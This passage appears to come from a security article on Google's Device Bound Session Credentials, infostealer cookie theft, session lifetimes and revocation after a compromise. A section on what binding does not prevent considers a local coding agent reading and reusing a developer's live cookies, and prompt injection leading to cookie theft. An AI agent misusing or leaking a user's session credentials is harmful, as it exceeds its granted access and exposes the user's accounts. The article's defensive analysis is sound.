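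Google has since turned on DBSC by default for Google Workspace customers and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, effective 28 May 2026, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Workspace administrators can't turn it off, but their audit logs show when a session was bound.

### Results and adoption

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that use DBSC, but they give no figure and don't explain how they measured it. A reduction is plausible, since the protocol directly blocks the usual form of replay, but the size matters to a site deciding whether to implement DBSC. DBSC's effect is also hard to separate from that of app-bound encryption, which Google has credited with a reduction of its own.

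Okta's data from August don't settle the question. More than 9,000 of the Google tokens had not reached their expiry dates, although DBSC had been on by default for two months. So infostealers were still collecting Google cookies, but some of these may predate the change, and others may have been useless without the key.

Adoption outside Google is still early. Okta, which took part in the trials, said in its study that these are "early days" for DBSC because each website has to add support on its servers. Microsoft helped design the standard. When Google asked for approval to release the feature in February 2026, neither Firefox's developers nor Safari's had taken a position on it.

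Hardware also limits DBSC. In 2024, Google expected Chrome to support it for roughly half of desktop users at first. The share should grow as people move to Windows 11, which requires a TPM. Google is also considering storing keys in software on devices without a suitable chip, though malware could presumably copy those keys more easily.

Google promised in April 2026 to add macOS support in an upcoming release, with the keys held in the Mac's Secure Enclave. As of December 2026, Windows appears to be the only operating system with a general release. For Linux, the developers have said only that they intend to support every platform eventually.

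DBSC therefore became available first where Chrome's cookies were already hardest to read. Developers who use Firefox, or Chrome on Linux without a keyring, have the most exposed cookies and can't yet use DBSC.

### What binding doesn't prevent

Malware that stays on the machine can copy each new cookie as it appears. With 10-minute cookies, it would have to copy and send out six an hour. According to Chromestatus, Google wants malware to be "forced to act locally", where security software has a better chance of finding it.

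A coding agent already acts locally, and the developer expects it to. Suppose the company dashboard used DBSC, and an agent read the developer's current cookie to find out why a chart was blank. A script can load the page in a few seconds, well within the cookie's lifetime. If the work takes longer, the agent can read the next cookie from the same place. Google's argument about detection is also weaker here, because security software has little reason to treat a developer's own agent as malware.

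DBSC is more useful against the cookie copies an agent leaves behind. A 14-day cookie that ends up in a model provider's logs, a bug report or a project file remains a risk for as long as the session lasts. A bound cookie would probably have expired before anyone found it. Binding would probably also help against prompt injection if the stolen cookie takes more than a few minutes to reach someone who can use it, although an automated attack could be faster.

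An agent that controls the running browser can use the session without copying anything, because Chrome renews the cookie for the agent just as it would for the user.

The TPM's role is also limited. Ackerman and colleagues promise that nobody can export the private key, but not that only Chrome can use it. Rubery writes only that attackers "typically" won't have access to the key. A program on the same device may be able to get the TPM to sign a challenge, but it would have to stay on the device to keep the session going.

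Malware present before the user logs in may also be able to interfere with the registration. Google is working on letting sites bind a session to a key they already trust, such as one in a hardware security key, instead of a new key created at login.

When a developer uses single sign-on to log in to a site through Google, DBSC can protect the Google session, but the site's own cookie remains an ordinary bearer credential unless the site has also adopted DBSC. Google's default protection would therefore not have stopped an attacker from replaying a stolen Claude cookie. Ackerman and colleagues describe planned support for binding the site's session to the same key as the login provider's session.

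Wider adoption of DBSC would also affect tools that copy cookies deliberately. Claude Cowork's cookie import, gstack and Browserbase's cookie sync all move sessions into another browser, which can't access the original browser's key. On a site that uses DBSC fully, the imported login would presumably stop working within minutes. Developers would have to either sign in separately in the agent's browser or let the agent use their own browser. Signing in separately is safer but less convenient.

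DBSC doesn't cover token files or API keys. For tokens, Okta recommends a related technique called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, in which a program must prove it holds a key before a service accepts its token. API keys need spending caps and limits on which network addresses can use them.

### Shorter sessions and fresh logins

Sites can limit the damage from stolen cookies without DBSC, most simply by ending sessions sooner. In Okta's data, 29% of the Anthropic tokens had not reached their expiry dates, compared with 94% of the Google ones. Longer cookie lifetimes at Google may explain part of the difference, though Okta doesn't say when the malware collected each token. Shorter sessions make people log in more often, while DBSC shortens the cookie's life without the user having to do anything.

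Short sessions give little protection against a local agent. Even if the dashboard ended sessions after an hour, the developer would usually have a current one open while working.

Requiring a fresh login for sensitive actions, as GitHub does, works better against both thieves and agents. The Claude thefts suggest that buying extra usage should be one of those actions. A fresh login would stop a thief from buying usage by hand, but it wouldn't stop automatic purchases that the user had approved in advance. A monthly spending limit protects better against those. Neither measure stops someone from using up the normal allowance or reading old conversations.

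Some services also check for signs that a session has moved. Okta sells a system that rechecks a session when its network address or device changes, and lets administrators end it across many services. Criminals try to avoid these checks with proxies, which hide their location, and with "anti-detect" browsers built for using stolen sessions. An agent on the developer's own laptop doesn't need these tools, because its requests already come from the expected network address. Restricting access to the company network wouldn't stop it either.

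### Revocation and password changes

Once someone has copied a cookie, the account's owner needs the server to stop accepting it. Several common reactions to a theft don't achieve this:

| Action | Effect on a copied session cookie |
|---|---|
| Removing the malware | None on existing copies |
| Clearing cookies in the browser | None on copies elsewhere |
| Signing out on the website | Usually ends that session, including any copy |
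| Logging out of all sessions | Should end every web session for the account |
| Changing the password | Depends on the site |

A password change ends existing sessions only if the site is designed to end them. Microsoft's Entra ID, for example, ends them early. A site that keeps a list of sessions can delete all of a user's entries when the password changes.

Other sites use signed tokens that carry the user's permissions, so their servers don't have to look up the session on each request. Unless such a site adds a separate check, a token can remain valid until it expires, even if the user changes the password. Most of the readable tokens of this kind in Okta's data lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but longer-lived refresh tokens could be used to get new ones.

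Claude accounts have no separate password. Changing the password on the linked Google or email account makes it harder for a thief to log in again, but it doesn't necessarily end an existing Claude session. Anthropic offers an option that logs the user out of all browsers, mobile devices and desktop apps.

Claude Code's tokens have their own page in the settings, where users can remove them one by one. Someone who uses only "Log out all sessions" may therefore leave an agent's login active. In April 2026 the blogger cyborghound, citing an entry in Anthropic's issue tracker, reported that Claude tokens still worked several days after using that option. This is one person's account of a compromised machine, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since, but removing both kinds of login takes little extra time.

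After a malware infection, Rubín recommends revoking sessions and replacing keys from a clean device, which ends the thief's access without giving the malware a new login to copy. The user can then clean the infected computer before signing in on it again. Zorz also advises ending active sessions at other online services, since the malware probably stole those too.

If a developer finds a session cookie in an agent's output or in a file it wrote, signing out of that website usually makes the exposed value useless. Deleting the conversation or the file is still sensible, but it doesn't end the session, and other copies may exist. If the agent also obtained Chrome's decryption key, the developer needs to sign out of every website they're logged in to in that browser.
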